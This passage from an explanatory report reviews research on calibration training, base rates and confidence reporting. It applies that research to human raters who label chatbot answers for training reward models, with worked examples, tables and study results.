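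The result may also be specific to this course. Kelly and Mandel point out that its materials focus on overconfidence, and that its tables for grading trainees have two levels of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. In a premortem, trainees look only for reasons an estimate might be wrong, not for reasons it might be better than it feels. A course that gave equal time to overconfidence and underconfidence might do better.

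Still, older evidence fits their conclusion. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 general-knowledge questions to 15 of the people they had trained three months to a year earlier, 12 untrained people, and 8 experts (including themselves) who knew the research on overconfidence. The trained group was the best calibrated, so the effect of training can last. Trained people claimed to be 100% sure on about 10% of questions and were right on 96% of those, compared with 22% and 85% for untrained people.

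But the trained group was no better at noticing which questions were hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff sorted the questions by difficulty in advance, for example by how similar two cities' populations were. They then divided the rise in people's confidence from the hard half to the easy half by the rise in their accuracy, so a perfect judge would score 1. Untrained people averaged 0.37 and trained people 0.30, which means that when accuracy rose by 20 points, the trained group's confidence rose by only about 6. The experts averaged 0.60, though all eight were underconfident overall. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff scored above average even among the experts, and wrote that they did not know how they had done it.

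Untrained people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and these errors cancel out on a test where they get about 78% right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff put that point at about 63% for the trained group, close to the 67% the group scored at the end of its training. They admit that the trained group may have been lucky to get a test as hard as those it had practised on.

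In Stone and Opel's study, too, students who had seen their calibration records reduced their overconfidence mainly by avoiding estimates of 0% and 100%. These studies suggest that calibration training mostly makes people less confident in general, and does little to teach them when they should be less confident.

Training that lowers raters' confidence helps on pairs where they are right about 63% of the time. But if the project then moves the same raters to easier pairs, where they are right 85% of the time, the training would make their labels worse. A project could train raters on pairs as difficult as the ones they will label, and retrain them when the difficulty changes. It could also skip the training and recalibrate the raters' probabilities afterwards.

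### Why ranges are too narrow, and how to score them

Kelly and Mandel found the largest gain on ranges, where people have the most room to improve. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) asked 54 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates for ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. Before training, the feedback group's ranges contained the right answer 42% of the time. Its members then received an email with graphs of their own results and advice to give wider ranges. On the next test, their ranges contained the right answer about 60% of the time, while the control group's rate hardly changed.

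If people's errors follow a bell curve, an "80%" range that contains the truth 42% of the time is only about 43% as wide as it should be. A range that contains the truth 60% of the time is about two thirds as wide as it should be, so these students were still badly overconfident after training. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, a 2004 paper by Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman, reported a similar figure, with some ranges only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

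A common explanation is that people start from a best guess and do not move far enough from it. Knowing more about a subject doesn't always help. The analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study gave slightly narrower ranges for the cities they knew better, and those ranges contained the true value slightly less often.

Kelly and Mandel counted only whether each range contained the truth, which makes it easy to score well without knowing anything. Someone could give a range of zero to ten billion people for nine cities out of ten, a silly range for the tenth, and be perfectly calibrated at 90%. In fact one analyst did give populations well above ten billion, more people than there are on Earth, though leaving this analyst out did not change the findings. A fair score has to penalise width as well as misses. The interval score does both:

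interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside the range

Here α is the chance of a miss that the range allows, so it is 0.1 for a 90% range, and each unit of distance between the range and the truth adds 20 points. Lower scores are better. Moving the upper end of a 90% range up by a tiny amount adds that amount to the score for certain, but subtracts 20 times as much if the truth lies above the range. The move therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance that the truth lies above the range is more than 1 in 20. The same is true at the lower end, so the best strategy is to leave out 5% on each side, which is an honest 90% range.

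A rater might score a chatbot's answer "between 4 and 7 out of 10". Nobody can check this until the project decides what the range is meant to contain. Suppose the project chooses the average score a large panel would give, rounded to a whole number, and the rater means the range as a 90% range. If the panel gives the answer a 6, the range scores 3, which is its width. If the panel gives it an 8, the range scores 3 + 20 × 1 = 23. A range of 3 to 8 would have scored 5 in both cases.

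There are ways to get wider ranges without a course. In 2010 Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge published a method that divides the whole scale into parts and asks people for the probability of each. Our rater might fill in the form like this:

| Panel's score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 6% | 15% | 22% | 24% | 17% | 10% | 3% | 1% |

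The rater's probabilities for 4 to 7 add up to only 78%, so that range is too narrow to be a 90% range, while those for 3 to 8 add up to 94%. If the table is right, the expected interval score is 8.8 for the range of 4 to 7 and 6.4 for 3 to 8. The rater has learned nothing new about the answer, but has had to consider 3 and 8 before dismissing them. In Haran, Moore and Morewedge's experiments, this method greatly reduced overconfidence. People who had used it also gave better-calibrated ranges when later asked for ordinary 90% ranges, so filling in the form may partly replace a training session.

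The wording of the question matters too. Soll and Klayman found that people were less overconfident when they gave the low and high ends as separate judgments than when they gave a single range. Kelly and Mandel report some evidence, including Soll and Klayman's paper, that people are better calibrated when they choose the confidence level themselves. For example, the rater could keep the range of 4 to 7 and call it a 78% range. But Kelly and Mandel note that encouraging people to consider alternatives to their best guess has found little support.

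Widening a range may not change what a reward model learns. The ranges 4 to 7 and 3 to 8 have the same midpoint, 5.5, so a project that trains only on midpoints gains nothing from the wider range. To benefit, it would need to store the width, or the whole row of probabilities, and give less weight to answers the rater is less sure about.

### From quiz questions to labels

Stone and Opel's main finding seems likely to hold for raters, because it makes sense for almost any task. A calibration record contains no information about canals or number theory, so it can't help a rater choose between two answers about them. For raters to choose the right answer more often, a project has to teach them about the subject or the mistakes chatbots make in it. But this teaching should come with a calibration record, since the lecture alone made students more overconfident on the easier slides.

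Raters who see their own record on hard factual comparisons will probably also become less overconfident on similar comparisons. It would be unwise to rely on trivia quizzes for this, because training on one kind of question may not improve calibration on another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training did not transfer at all to two tasks. In the second half of Babadimas and colleagues' experiment, the students also gave ranges for questions about petroleum engineering. The trained group did better than on its own first quiz but no better than the control group, even though only the subject had changed. A project that trains raters should therefore use known-answer items that resemble the real work, such as pairs of chatbot answers that specialists have already checked.

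Quick feedback is harder to arrange. Kelly and Mandel mention weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as groups with excellent calibration, all of whom soon find out whether they were right. A rater on an ordinary labelling job may never find out whether a label was right. When the uncertainty is about taste, a panel's votes could serve as the correct answer, much as survey responses did for Sieck and Arkes, but the rater would then be learning to predict the panel.

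It may be unreasonable to expect good calibration from raters who don't get such feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people who know how all their earlier judgments turned out should always expect to be calibrated. People who don't know this, and who are judging cases they see as interchangeable, should expect it only if they also see the cases as independent. Raters often have good reason to think the cases are not independent. Suppose a rater sees 50 pairs that all depend on whether a certain drug is safe in pregnancy, and is 80% sure that it is. It is reasonable to say 80% each time, but the rater will be right on either all 50 pairs or none of them. A calibration record built from those pairs would look poor in both cases, and a rater who adjusted to it would be learning from a single question.

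## Teaching base rates, and what base rates do to labels

Unlike calibration feedback, which is about the rater, a base rate is about the answers being rated, so knowing it can change which label a rater should choose as well as how confident the rater should be. Short courses can teach people to use base rates, and one such course made forecasts of world events more accurate. But knowing base rates can also make labels less accurate. People who know that a fault is rare miss more cases of it, and if several raters each allow for the same base rate, combining their answers can produce a badly wrong probability.

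### What a suspicion is worth

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers contain an invented citation. A rater with no search engine can only judge a reference by whether it looks odd. This rater suspects 80% of the answers with an invented citation and 20% of the rest. If the rater suspects an answer, how likely is it to contain an invented citation?

It is tempting to say 80%, but Bayes' rule gives a much lower figure:

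P(invented | suspected) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 = 17%

The top line is the share of all answers that have an invented citation and also arouse suspicion. The bottom line is the share of all answers that arouse suspicion, rightly or wrongly. The same sum is easier to follow in counts of 1,000 answers:

| | Suspected | Not suspected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
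| Sound citations | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The rater suspects 230 answers of containing an invented citation and is right about 40 of them, or 17%. The suspicion is still useful, because a suspected answer is more than three times as likely as the average answer to contain an invented citation. Of the 770 answers the rater doesn't suspect, 10 contain one, or 1.3%.

A third way to do the calculation uses odds. The base rate sets the odds that an answer is bad at 1 to 19. Suspicion is four times as common among bad answers as among sound ones (80% against 20%), so it raises the odds to 4 to 19, which is again 17%. Statisticians call this multiplier of four the likelihood ratio. It comes from the rater's own evidence, while the 1 to 19 comes from the project's records.

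Someone has to measure the base rate and the rater's accuracy first. If specialists check 400 answers at random and find 20 with invented citations, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. If a rater suspects 80% of the answers with invented citations and 20% of those without, the chance that a suspected answer contains one is then between 11% and 23%. The 80% and 20% have to come from the rater's results on items whose correct labels are already known. The base rate is likely to change whenever the developers update the chatbot.

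### Teaching the sum in counts

Most people can't do this calculation without help. *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, by Steib, Büchter and colleagues, cites a review of many experiments in which about 5% of untrained people got such problems right when the numbers were given as probabilities, and about 25% when they were given as counts. Counts simplify the arithmetic and make the role of the base rate visible. The 190 false suspicions outnumber the 40 correct ones because there are so many more sound answers than faulty ones.

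In 2001 the psychologists Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer published an experiment on teaching Bayesian reasoning in less than two hours. Steib and colleagues cite it as evidence that people taught with counts improve more than people taught with probabilities, especially when tested some time later. The results of their own, larger experiment are less encouraging about what people retain.

They randomly assigned 515 German students of law or medicine to one of four computer courses or to no course. The courses took about 32 minutes on average, including a ten-minute exercise. All the test questions gave the numbers as probabilities, as a medical leaflet might, and an answer counted as correct only if it was within half a percentage point. Before the courses, students got about 15% of the questions right. These are the estimates for students with average school grades in mathematics:

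| Course | Right straight afterwards | Right eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Counts with a double tree | 72% | 57% |
| Probability tree, as taught in schools | 58% | 38% |
| Counts without a diagram | 56% | 34% |
| Counts with a unit square | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 26% | 25% |

For the citation example, a double tree would start with 1,000 answers and split them into 50 bad and 950 sound. It would then split the bad answers into 40 suspected and 10 unsuspected, and the sound answers into 190 suspected and 760 unsuspected. Finally, it would join the branches into 230 suspected and 770 unsuspected answers. A unit square shows the same groups as areas.

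After eight weeks, the students who had learned counts without a diagram were only nine points ahead of those who had taken no course. The double tree group was 32 points ahead, although the share of its members who sketched the tree with counts in it had fallen from 79% straight after the course to 50%. In earlier research that Steib and colleagues cite, people who were given a completed double tree without any teaching got about 60% right. The tasks and participants differed, so the comparison is rough, but a diagram on the rater's screen may help about as much as a half-hour course taken two months ago.

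The bigger problem for a feedback project is that every question in this study supplied the base rate and both rates of suspicion. If a project knows those three numbers, it can record whether the rater was suspicious and calculate the 17% itself, so its raters don't need to know how. Teaching raters about base rates makes most sense when they have to find a suitable one themselves, as forecasters routinely do.

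### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency sponsored tournaments in which volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. One of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments on its forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, and *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four.

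The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to receive a short course in probability or no training. The course took about 45 minutes in the first two years and was always meant to take an hour or less. It first taught forecasters to look for a comparison class, a group of similar cases whose base rate can serve as a starting point. Other lessons covered averaging several estimates, using statistical models, and avoiding common biases such as overconfidence.

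Chang and colleagues illustrate comparison classes with the American claim in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. At the time of the invasion, about 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the figure to about 13%, and looking only at the Middle East raises it to about 17%. All three are far below the near certainty that policymakers took from the intelligence reports. The example also shows that a case rarely has a single base rate. A rater checking for invented citations might use their rate in all answers, in answers about law, or in answers about law that name an obscure court.

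The results for forecasters with and without the probability course were:

| Year | Brier score without the course | Brier score with the course | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The abstract gives the range as 6% to 11%, but the detailed results include the 12% in year 2. These scores use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. On a yes/no question, they are twice as large as the scores in earlier sections, so a forecaster who always says 50% would score 0.5.

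The improvement was modest but appeared in all four years. Mellers and colleagues found that the course improved resolution as well as calibration, whereas feedback on calibration alone had mostly failed to improve resolution. This makes sense if forecasters used base rates. Someone who looks up how often ceasefires last and how often finance ministers resign will rightly give the two questions different probabilities.

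It is less clear that base rates were responsible. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the course's principles they had used in a forecast. They ticked comparison classes for 580 explanations, and those forecasts were more accurate on average than forecasts ticked for any other principle. Their standardised score was 0.17, against 0.37 for trained forecasters' explanations with no principle ticked (lower is better). But forecasters chose when to tick a box, so better forecasters may have preferred this principle. Forecasts ticked for "post-mortem analysis" had the worst score, 1.04, and Chang and colleagues think this is because people write post-mortems after a forecast has gone badly. If so, a tick can reflect how the forecast was already going as much as the value of the principle.

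In the first year, a second group took a different course, on imagining best and worst cases and questioning assumptions. The steps listed for it don't include comparison classes, yet its members improved by 11%, about as much as the probability group. With a larger sample that included people working in teams, Mellers and colleagues found the probability course somewhat better. Still, much of the gain may come from any course that gets people to consider more than their first idea. Chang and colleagues say it would be going too far to dismiss the other principles.

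The forecasters were also very unlike most raters, and had advantages that a rater with two minutes per pair lacks. In the first two years, they needed a degree to enter and had to complete about two hours of tests, and 64% had some postgraduate training. The four-year comparison includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. They spent around four hours a week on forecasting. In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, during which forecasters could read the news and change their minds. Every question eventually had an answer, and forecasters could see their scores.

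Some of the benefit appeared early. Among people working alone in the first year, forecasts from a question's first week scored 0.40 with the course and 0.44 without it, where lower is better. The results for newcomers are more relevant to a project that is always hiring. The course improved their scores by 10%, 3% and 7% in years 2 to 4, though none of these differences was statistically reliable by itself. For veterans, who had already spent at least a year in the same group, the gains were 13% and 9% in years 2 and 3.

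### When people know that a fault is rare

Forecasters usually improve an estimate by moving it towards the base rate. Labelling is different because a label often has to be yes or no, and because people miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer, though they also raise fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it occurs in airport baggage screening and in radiology.

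*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) first reanalyses an older experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into "blast" (cancerous) and "non-blast". The students practised with feedback and then worked without it. Before each block of images, the experimenters told them the exact share of blasts. One group of 39 students saw blocks with 25%, 50% and 75% blasts. Another 57 students began with 50%, then some saw blocks with 10% and the others saw blocks with 90%.

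Students missed a larger share of the blasts when blasts were rarer, and at 10% prevalence they missed 51.1%. Epping and colleagues then combined seven students' answers for each image by majority vote, which reduced both misses and false alarms in almost every condition. However, the majority missed more blasts than individual students did at 10% prevalence, and raised more false alarms at 90%.

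Voting made the shared error more common here, as it does when most raters favour a longer, wrong answer. If each person independently misses a blast 51.1% of the time, a majority in a group of seven will miss it about 52.4% of the time.

The majority vote was worse than a single student at finding blasts, but it may well have made fewer errors in total, because false alarms fell as the number of votes rose and 90% of the images were non-blasts.

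### Fewer errors, more misses

A rater who wants to make as few errors as possible should miss a larger share of cases when they are rare. In the citation example, a rater who flags every suspicious answer makes 190 false alarms and misses 10 invented citations, or 200 errors in total. A rater who flags nothing makes only 50. A suspicious answer has a 17% chance of containing an invented citation, so a rater who knows the base rate and wants to minimize errors will flag nothing and miss every invented citation in the batch.

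More generally, flagging an answer reduces total errors only if the chance of a fault is above 50%, so with a base rate of b, the evidence has to multiply the odds of a fault by more than (1 − b)/b. This threshold is 1 when half the answers are bad, 4 when 20% are, 9 when 10% are and 19 when 5% are.

The same reasoning makes the students look less careless. Suppose someone labels 84% of images correctly when half of them show blasts, and makes equal shares of misses and false alarms. If the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for each type of cell, the centres of the two curves are two standard deviations apart. When blasts fall to 10% of the images, the rule that minimises total errors misses 54% of the blasts and raises false alarms on 2% of the other images. Total errors fall from 16% to 7%. So missing about half the blasts doesn't show whether the students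 were behaving ideally. Epping and colleagues treat the prevalence effect as a cognitive bias, but some of it may come from correctly minimising total errors, which is the wrong goal.

It is the wrong goal whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. In the citation example, flagging every suspected answer catches 40 invented citations but also wrongly flags 190 sound answers. This is worthwhile if a miss is more than 4.75 times (190/40) as bad as a false alarm. A sensible project would tell its raters roughly how much worse a miss is, because they can't work that out from the base rate.

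The number of wrong labels is also a poor measure of how useful the labels are for training. If the rater flags nothing, only 5% of the labels are wrong, but a model trained on them learns nothing about invented citations. If the rater flags every answer they suspect, 20% of the labels are wrong, but flags are four times as common on bad answers as on sound ones, and a model can learn from that difference. It would also learn some of the rater's mistakes, such as distrust of real but obscure journals.

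Base rates do less harm when raters compare two answers. Suppose two otherwise equally good answers, A and B, each have a 5% chance of containing an invented citation, and the rater suspects A but not B. Among such pairs, 17% have the fault only in A, 1% have it only in B, and almost all the rest have it in neither. If only one answer has the fault, it is 16 times as likely to be A as B, whatever the base rate, so the rater should prefer B. The base rate matters only if A is better in some other way, such as clarity, because the rater must then weigh that certain advantage against a 17% risk. The prevalence effect is therefore mainly a concern for projects that ask raters to flag faults one answer at a time.

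### Learning a base rate from feedback

Few raters are told an exact base rate, but they can learn one from items with known answers. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) studied this on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images in contests for small prizes. The 803 participants sorted pictures of skin lesions into melanomas and harmless moles, in blocks of 80. Melanomas made up either 20% or 50% of a block, and the app did not tell participants which. Participants either learned whether each answer was right or got no such feedback.

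With feedback, people were more reluctant to say "melanoma" when melanomas were rare, and they missed more of them. Without feedback, rarity made no reliable difference. The base rate mostly changed how much evidence people wanted before saying "melanoma", and hardly affected how well they could tell the two kinds of lesion apart. Wolfe suggests that people react to the errors they notice. When melanomas are rare, most errors are false alarms, so people say "melanoma" less often.

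After a block with feedback and few melanomas, people also remained more reluctant to call an image a melanoma throughout the next block, even if half of its images were melanomas. The effect showed no sign of fading over a day. So a project that trains raters on known-answer items also teaches them a base rate, even if unintentionally. If 2% of the training items contain a dangerous answer, raters may remain reluctant to flag danger when they move to a batch where it is common.

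Epping and colleagues used the same app to test whether a project can turn this to its advantage. In their field experiment, 290 people judged images of blood cells. One third of the images came with feedback and counted towards the prizes, and the rest stood for the unlabelled images in a real project. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images for everyone, but 20% of the feedback images for some people and 50% for others. In each group, some people answered yes or no, and others used a slider to state the probability of a blast. A version of the Brier score decided the slider users' prizes.

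People who saw 50% blasts in the feedback missed fewer blasts among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. This held for both kinds of answer and for both individuals and groups of nine, and it brought the two error rates much closer together. However, non-blasts were four times as common as blasts among the unlabelled images, so each percentage point added to the false alarm rate caused as many errors as four points added to the miss rate.

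The effects of asking for probabilities showed up most clearly when only 20% of the feedback images were blasts. Epping and colleagues also adjusted the stated probabilities with a recalibration formula, fitted to the feedback images. They did this first for each person and then again for the average of nine people:

| Labels, with 20% blasts in the feedback | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
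| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated probability | 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, average probability | between 9% and 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated, then the average too | about 9% | about 3% |

Individuals missed blasts about equally often whether they gave probabilities or yes-or-no answers, but averaging probabilities worked much better than voting. A person who says 45% has missed the blast, but the 45% still raises the group's average, while a "no" doesn't record the person's doubt.

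The last row has fewer total errors as well as fewer misses. When 20% of the images are blasts, it has about 4 errors per 100 images, while nine yes/no answers produce more than 5 from the misses alone. One person's answers were wrong on between 15% and 20% of images, and someone who never answered "blast" would have been wrong on 20%.

Epping and colleagues then trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them on new images against the true answers. The networks largely reproduced the pattern in the labels. Those trained on yes/no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% the labels missed. Networks trained on average probabilities missed fewer, and those trained on the twice-recalibrated labels missed the fewest. Recalibrating twice also gave the best-calibrated labels and networks, while recalibrating only the individuals gave the worst. Every network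 was less well calibrated than the labels it was trained on.

This is one of the few experiments that follow a change in people's probabilities through to a trained model, so it deserves some weight. But the models classified cells, the judgments were quick and had a definite answer, and there were only 532 original images. The error bars come from repeated random draws from the same people's answers, so they are of little use for predicting how a different crowd would do. Two of the researchers also work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.

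### Counting one base rate three times

Recalibrating each person made the group far worse, but a second recalibration then made it better than it had ever been. This is the strangest result in the table, and the citation example suggests a reason for it.

Suppose three raters read the same answer and all become suspicious, each for a different reason, so that their evidence is independent. Each suspicion multiplies the odds by 4. The base rate applies once, so the correct odds are

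(1/19) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/19, which is a probability of 77%

Counts give the same result. On average, all three raters suspect 25.6 of the 50 bad answers (50 × 0.8³) and 7.6 of the 950 sound ones (950 × 0.2³), so 77% of the answers they all suspect are bad (25.6 out of 33.2).

Now suppose all three raters have taken a good course on base rates. Each works out correctly that the chance is 17%, and reports it. If the project treats the reports as independent evidence and multiplies their odds, it gets

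(4/19)³ = 64/6,859, which is a probability of 0.9%

The project has counted the base rate, odds of 1 to 19, three times instead of once. It therefore concludes that an answer is safer than one nobody has read, even though three people have independently found something wrong with it. If the project averages the reports instead, it gets a 17% chance that the answer is unsound, as if the second and third raters had added nothing. A majority vote does no better, since all three raters think the answer is probably sound.

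| How the project combines the three raters | Probability of an invented citation |
|---|---|
| Multiplies the odds they report | 0.9% |
| Averages the probabilities they report | 17% |
| Multiplies their evidence and applies the base rate once | 77% |

The blood cell labels were probably affected in a similar way to the 17% row. Recalibrating a person who is often wrong moves their probabilities towards the base rate, which is right given only that person's evidence. The average of nine such people also stays close to the base rate, although nine people together know much more than one. In an example from Epping and colleagues, about 75% of the images with an average label between 29% and 43% were blasts. The second recalibration raised those labels above 50%, which is why so many misses disappeared. Epping and colleagues attribute the poor result to overcorrection, and to estimates that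 become unstable when each person has judged only a modest number of feedback images. That may also have contributed.

The 77% figure assumes that the three raters' suspicions are independent. If all three were suspicious because of the same odd journal name, they share a single piece of evidence and 17% is correct. For real raters, the correct figure will usually be somewhere in between. A project can estimate it by counting how many of the known-answer items that three raters suspected were bad. Three independent raters would all suspect only about 33 in 1,000 ordinary answers, so this takes a large set of items.

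### When a label should include the base rate

A rater's probability should include the base rate if the project will act on it directly or train a model on it as a soft label without adjustment. If one rater sees each answer, and the project sends everything above 15% to a specialist, 17% is the right number to report. A model trained on labels of 80% would predict an invented citation in most suspicious-looking answers, when only about one in six has one.

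If the project will combine several raters' reports, it is better to collect only the evidence from each rater and add the base rate once at the end. The project can ask raters to imagine that half of all such answers contain an invented citation. The starting odds are then 1 to 1, so a suspicion that multiplies the odds by 4 becomes 80%, and the project can turn three reports of 80% into the correct 77%. But people may find it hard to ignore a base rate they know. Giving them feedback on a set of items in which half are bad may have the same effect without any explanation, which is roughly how the balanced feedback worked for blood cells.

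Storing evidence is also safer when the labelled batch differs from ordinary use, as it may when developers deliberately pick difficult answers. If 30% of such a batch contained invented citations, an answer that a labeller suspected would have a 63% chance of containing one. An ordinary answer that raised the same suspicion would still have a 17% chance. A label that includes the batch's base rate is therefore wrong for answers outside the batch until someone corrects it.

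For the same reason, a correction fitted to balanced items gives probabilities that assume half the answers are bad. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known-answer items, one with the real base rate for measuring raters' performance, and another for feedback, with whatever mix produces the errors that harm the project least.

Raters can label either the chance that a citation is invented or the strength of the evidence that it is, as long as they all label the same thing. If the instructions don't mention base rates, a rater who has taken a probability course may write 17% where an equally suspicious colleague writes 80%. Their average, 49%, measures neither the chance nor the evidence.

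## Asking untrained raters for probabilities and correcting them afterwards

A project that wants probabilities could ask untrained raters for them and correct the answers statistically. Asking seems worthwhile on slow or difficult tasks, even without correction, although the evidence is mixed. Correction can remove consistent over- or underconfidence, probably better than calibration training can. But it can't help a rater find the right answer, and it can make the probabilities less accurate once the rater's habits change.

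### Probabilities as raters give them

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny, blurry photographs in ten classes, such as frog, truck and aeroplane. For an earlier dataset, about 51 people labelled each image with a single class, and the share of votes for each class served as a soft label. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, tried to get equally good labels from about six people per image. They asked 248 online workers for the most likely class, an optional second class, the probability of each, and all the classes that the image definitely did not show.

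They then trained image-recognition networks on 900 of these labels and 6,100 ordinary hard labels. These networks were about as good at predicting how people would label new images as networks trained on the 51 votes. Their cross-entropy error (lower is better) was 1.37, compared with 1.33 with the votes and 2.03 with hard labels alone.

However, the six people took a median of 32 seconds per label, compared with 1.8 seconds for a simple vote. That adds up to 192 seconds of work per image for six people giving probabilities and 92 seconds for 51 people voting, so Collins and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method gains anything for the time spent. A shorter form might be more efficient. Using only the most likely class and its probability gave an error of 1.32 for an estimated 77 seconds of work per image, though this estimate assumes that each part of the form took equally long.

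It is also unclear how much the probabilities contributed. When the researchers ignored them and split each label evenly between a person's two chosen classes, the error was 1.30, compared with 1.28 when they used all the information. That difference is well within the margins of error, which were about 0.06. Much of the benefit may have come from people naming a second class, which showed, for example, that a truck looks a bit like a car. A rater who compares two chatbot answers has no second class to name.

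Extra seconds matter less when the task is already slow. In *Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations*, Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues (2022) asked 300 people whether they could hear a jackhammer in 20 ten-second recordings of street noise. The researchers had mixed the recordings themselves, so they knew the answers, and they included drills and idling engines to make the task hard. One group only answered yes or no. Another also rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. For each recording, a third group made five choices between a bonus if their answer was right and a lottery with a 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% chance of the same bonus. If someone chose to bet on their answer over the 60% lottery but preferred the 70% one, the researchers recorded their confidence as 65%. Calibration courses use this method, called the equivalent-bet test, to teach people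 to give probabilities.

The yes-or-no answers were more accurate in both groups that reported confidence. Méndez Méndez and colleagues suggest that the extra question made people pay more attention and reconsider their first answer, which they could still change. The researchers didn't record whether people changed their answers. If this explanation is right, asking for a probability could improve even a dataset that stores only hard labels.

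The researchers estimated that the gain in accuracy was about the same as from adding a second person per recording, and that it took 10% more time. The 10% figure is uncertain because their software failed to time the two confidence groups, so they had to time 20 new people on each version. The median time was 6.5 minutes without confidence reports, 7.2 with bets and 7.7 with ratings, but the mean was lower with bets (6.6 minutes) than without confidence reports (8.4).

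Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, went on to train language models, though only to sort short texts into categories. One dataset contained tweets about Covid vaccines, sorted by the writer's attitude, and the other contained articles debunking Covid rumours, sorted by topic. The scores below are F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms and reach 100 for a perfect classifier:

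| Labels used for training | Tweets | Debunking articles |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label, plain majority vote | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Hard label, votes weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| Soft label from confidence | 73.7 | 71.1 |
| Soft label from confidence and second choices | 74.5 | not collected |
| Soft label, corrected by agreement with others | 75.2 | 70.4 |

On the tweets, about two thirds of the gain from 70.2 to 74.5 came from giving confident raters' votes more weight while keeping the final label hard. On the articles, this weighting accounted for about half of the gain from 67.1 to 71.1. So a project that trains on hard labels can still use confidence if several raters judge each case.

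These people rated their confidence on a scale instead of stating probabilities. Wu and colleagues then converted the ratings, so that a 5 out of 5 on the tweets became 100%, a 4 became 90% and a 1 became 60%. They chose this conversion because it produced the best classifiers, so the results probably look better than they should. They also tested the classifiers on texts that people had been confident about and had agreed on, so the scores are little guide to how the classifiers handle doubtful cases.

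Confidence was less useful in an experiment on finding shapes hidden in cluttered pictures. In *Enhancing Image Classification Capabilities of Crowdsourcing-Based Methods through Expanded Input Elicitation*, Yasmin, Grassel and colleagues (2021) collected answers from 206 people. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer for 71% of the 136 pictures, the same as a plain majority vote. When the researchers trained classifiers to combine people's answers, adding average confidence raised accuracy from 72–76% to 80–82% on the more varied pictures, but lowered it from 86–89% to 81–86% on the others. Yasmin and colleagues noticed that people could not properly tell apart two of the target shapes in the second group, which may have made them falsely confident.

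### A proof that confidence doesn't help

Li and Varshney (2017), in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, argue that projects should let people skip questions but not ask how confident they are. In their mathematical model, each person answers several yes-or-no questions that together identify the right category. Two questions, for example, are enough to pick out one of four consonants in a recording. The project then adds up the votes, giving each person a weight of

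μ⁻ⁿ

where μ is the crowd's average accuracy and n is the number of questions the person answered. If μ is 80%, someone who answers three questions gets a weight of 1.95 and someone who answers one gets 1.25. People who know more skip less, so they count for more. Reported confidence does not appear in the formula.

The model assumes that everyone is honest, that people know their own chance of being right, that the questions are equally hard, and that people report confidence in a few coarse levels. The result comes from a step in the derivation, not from these assumptions. To find a single weight for everyone who answered n questions, Li and Varshney replace the accuracy at each reported level of confidence with the crowd's average accuracy. This removes confidence from the problem before the weights are calculated, so the proof doesn't show that a rule using confidence would do no better.

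They accept that exact probabilities would help, but they doubt that people can distinguish more than about seven levels of confidence. Even two levels can be valuable. If a person's chance of being right is p, the best weight for their vote is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose one rater is 90% sure of answer A, two others are each 60% sure of answer B, and all three are well calibrated and judge independently. Answer A gets a weight of 2.20 and answer B a combined weight of 0.81, so the project should choose A. With three raters like these, following the confident one is right 90% of the time, while a majority vote is right only 79% of the time.

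This advantage depends on calibration. If the rater who says 90% is right only 60% of the time, it is better to follow the majority, which is right 65% of the time. That may be why using confidence often works poorly in practice. *Modelling Cognitive Bias in Crowdsourcing Systems* (Saab, Elhajj and colleagues, 2019) also found that methods based on confidence did worse than other ways of combining answers. Letting people skip can waste part of the budget, as *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* points out, and it leaves the uncertain cases without labels.

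### Learning what each rater's confidence means

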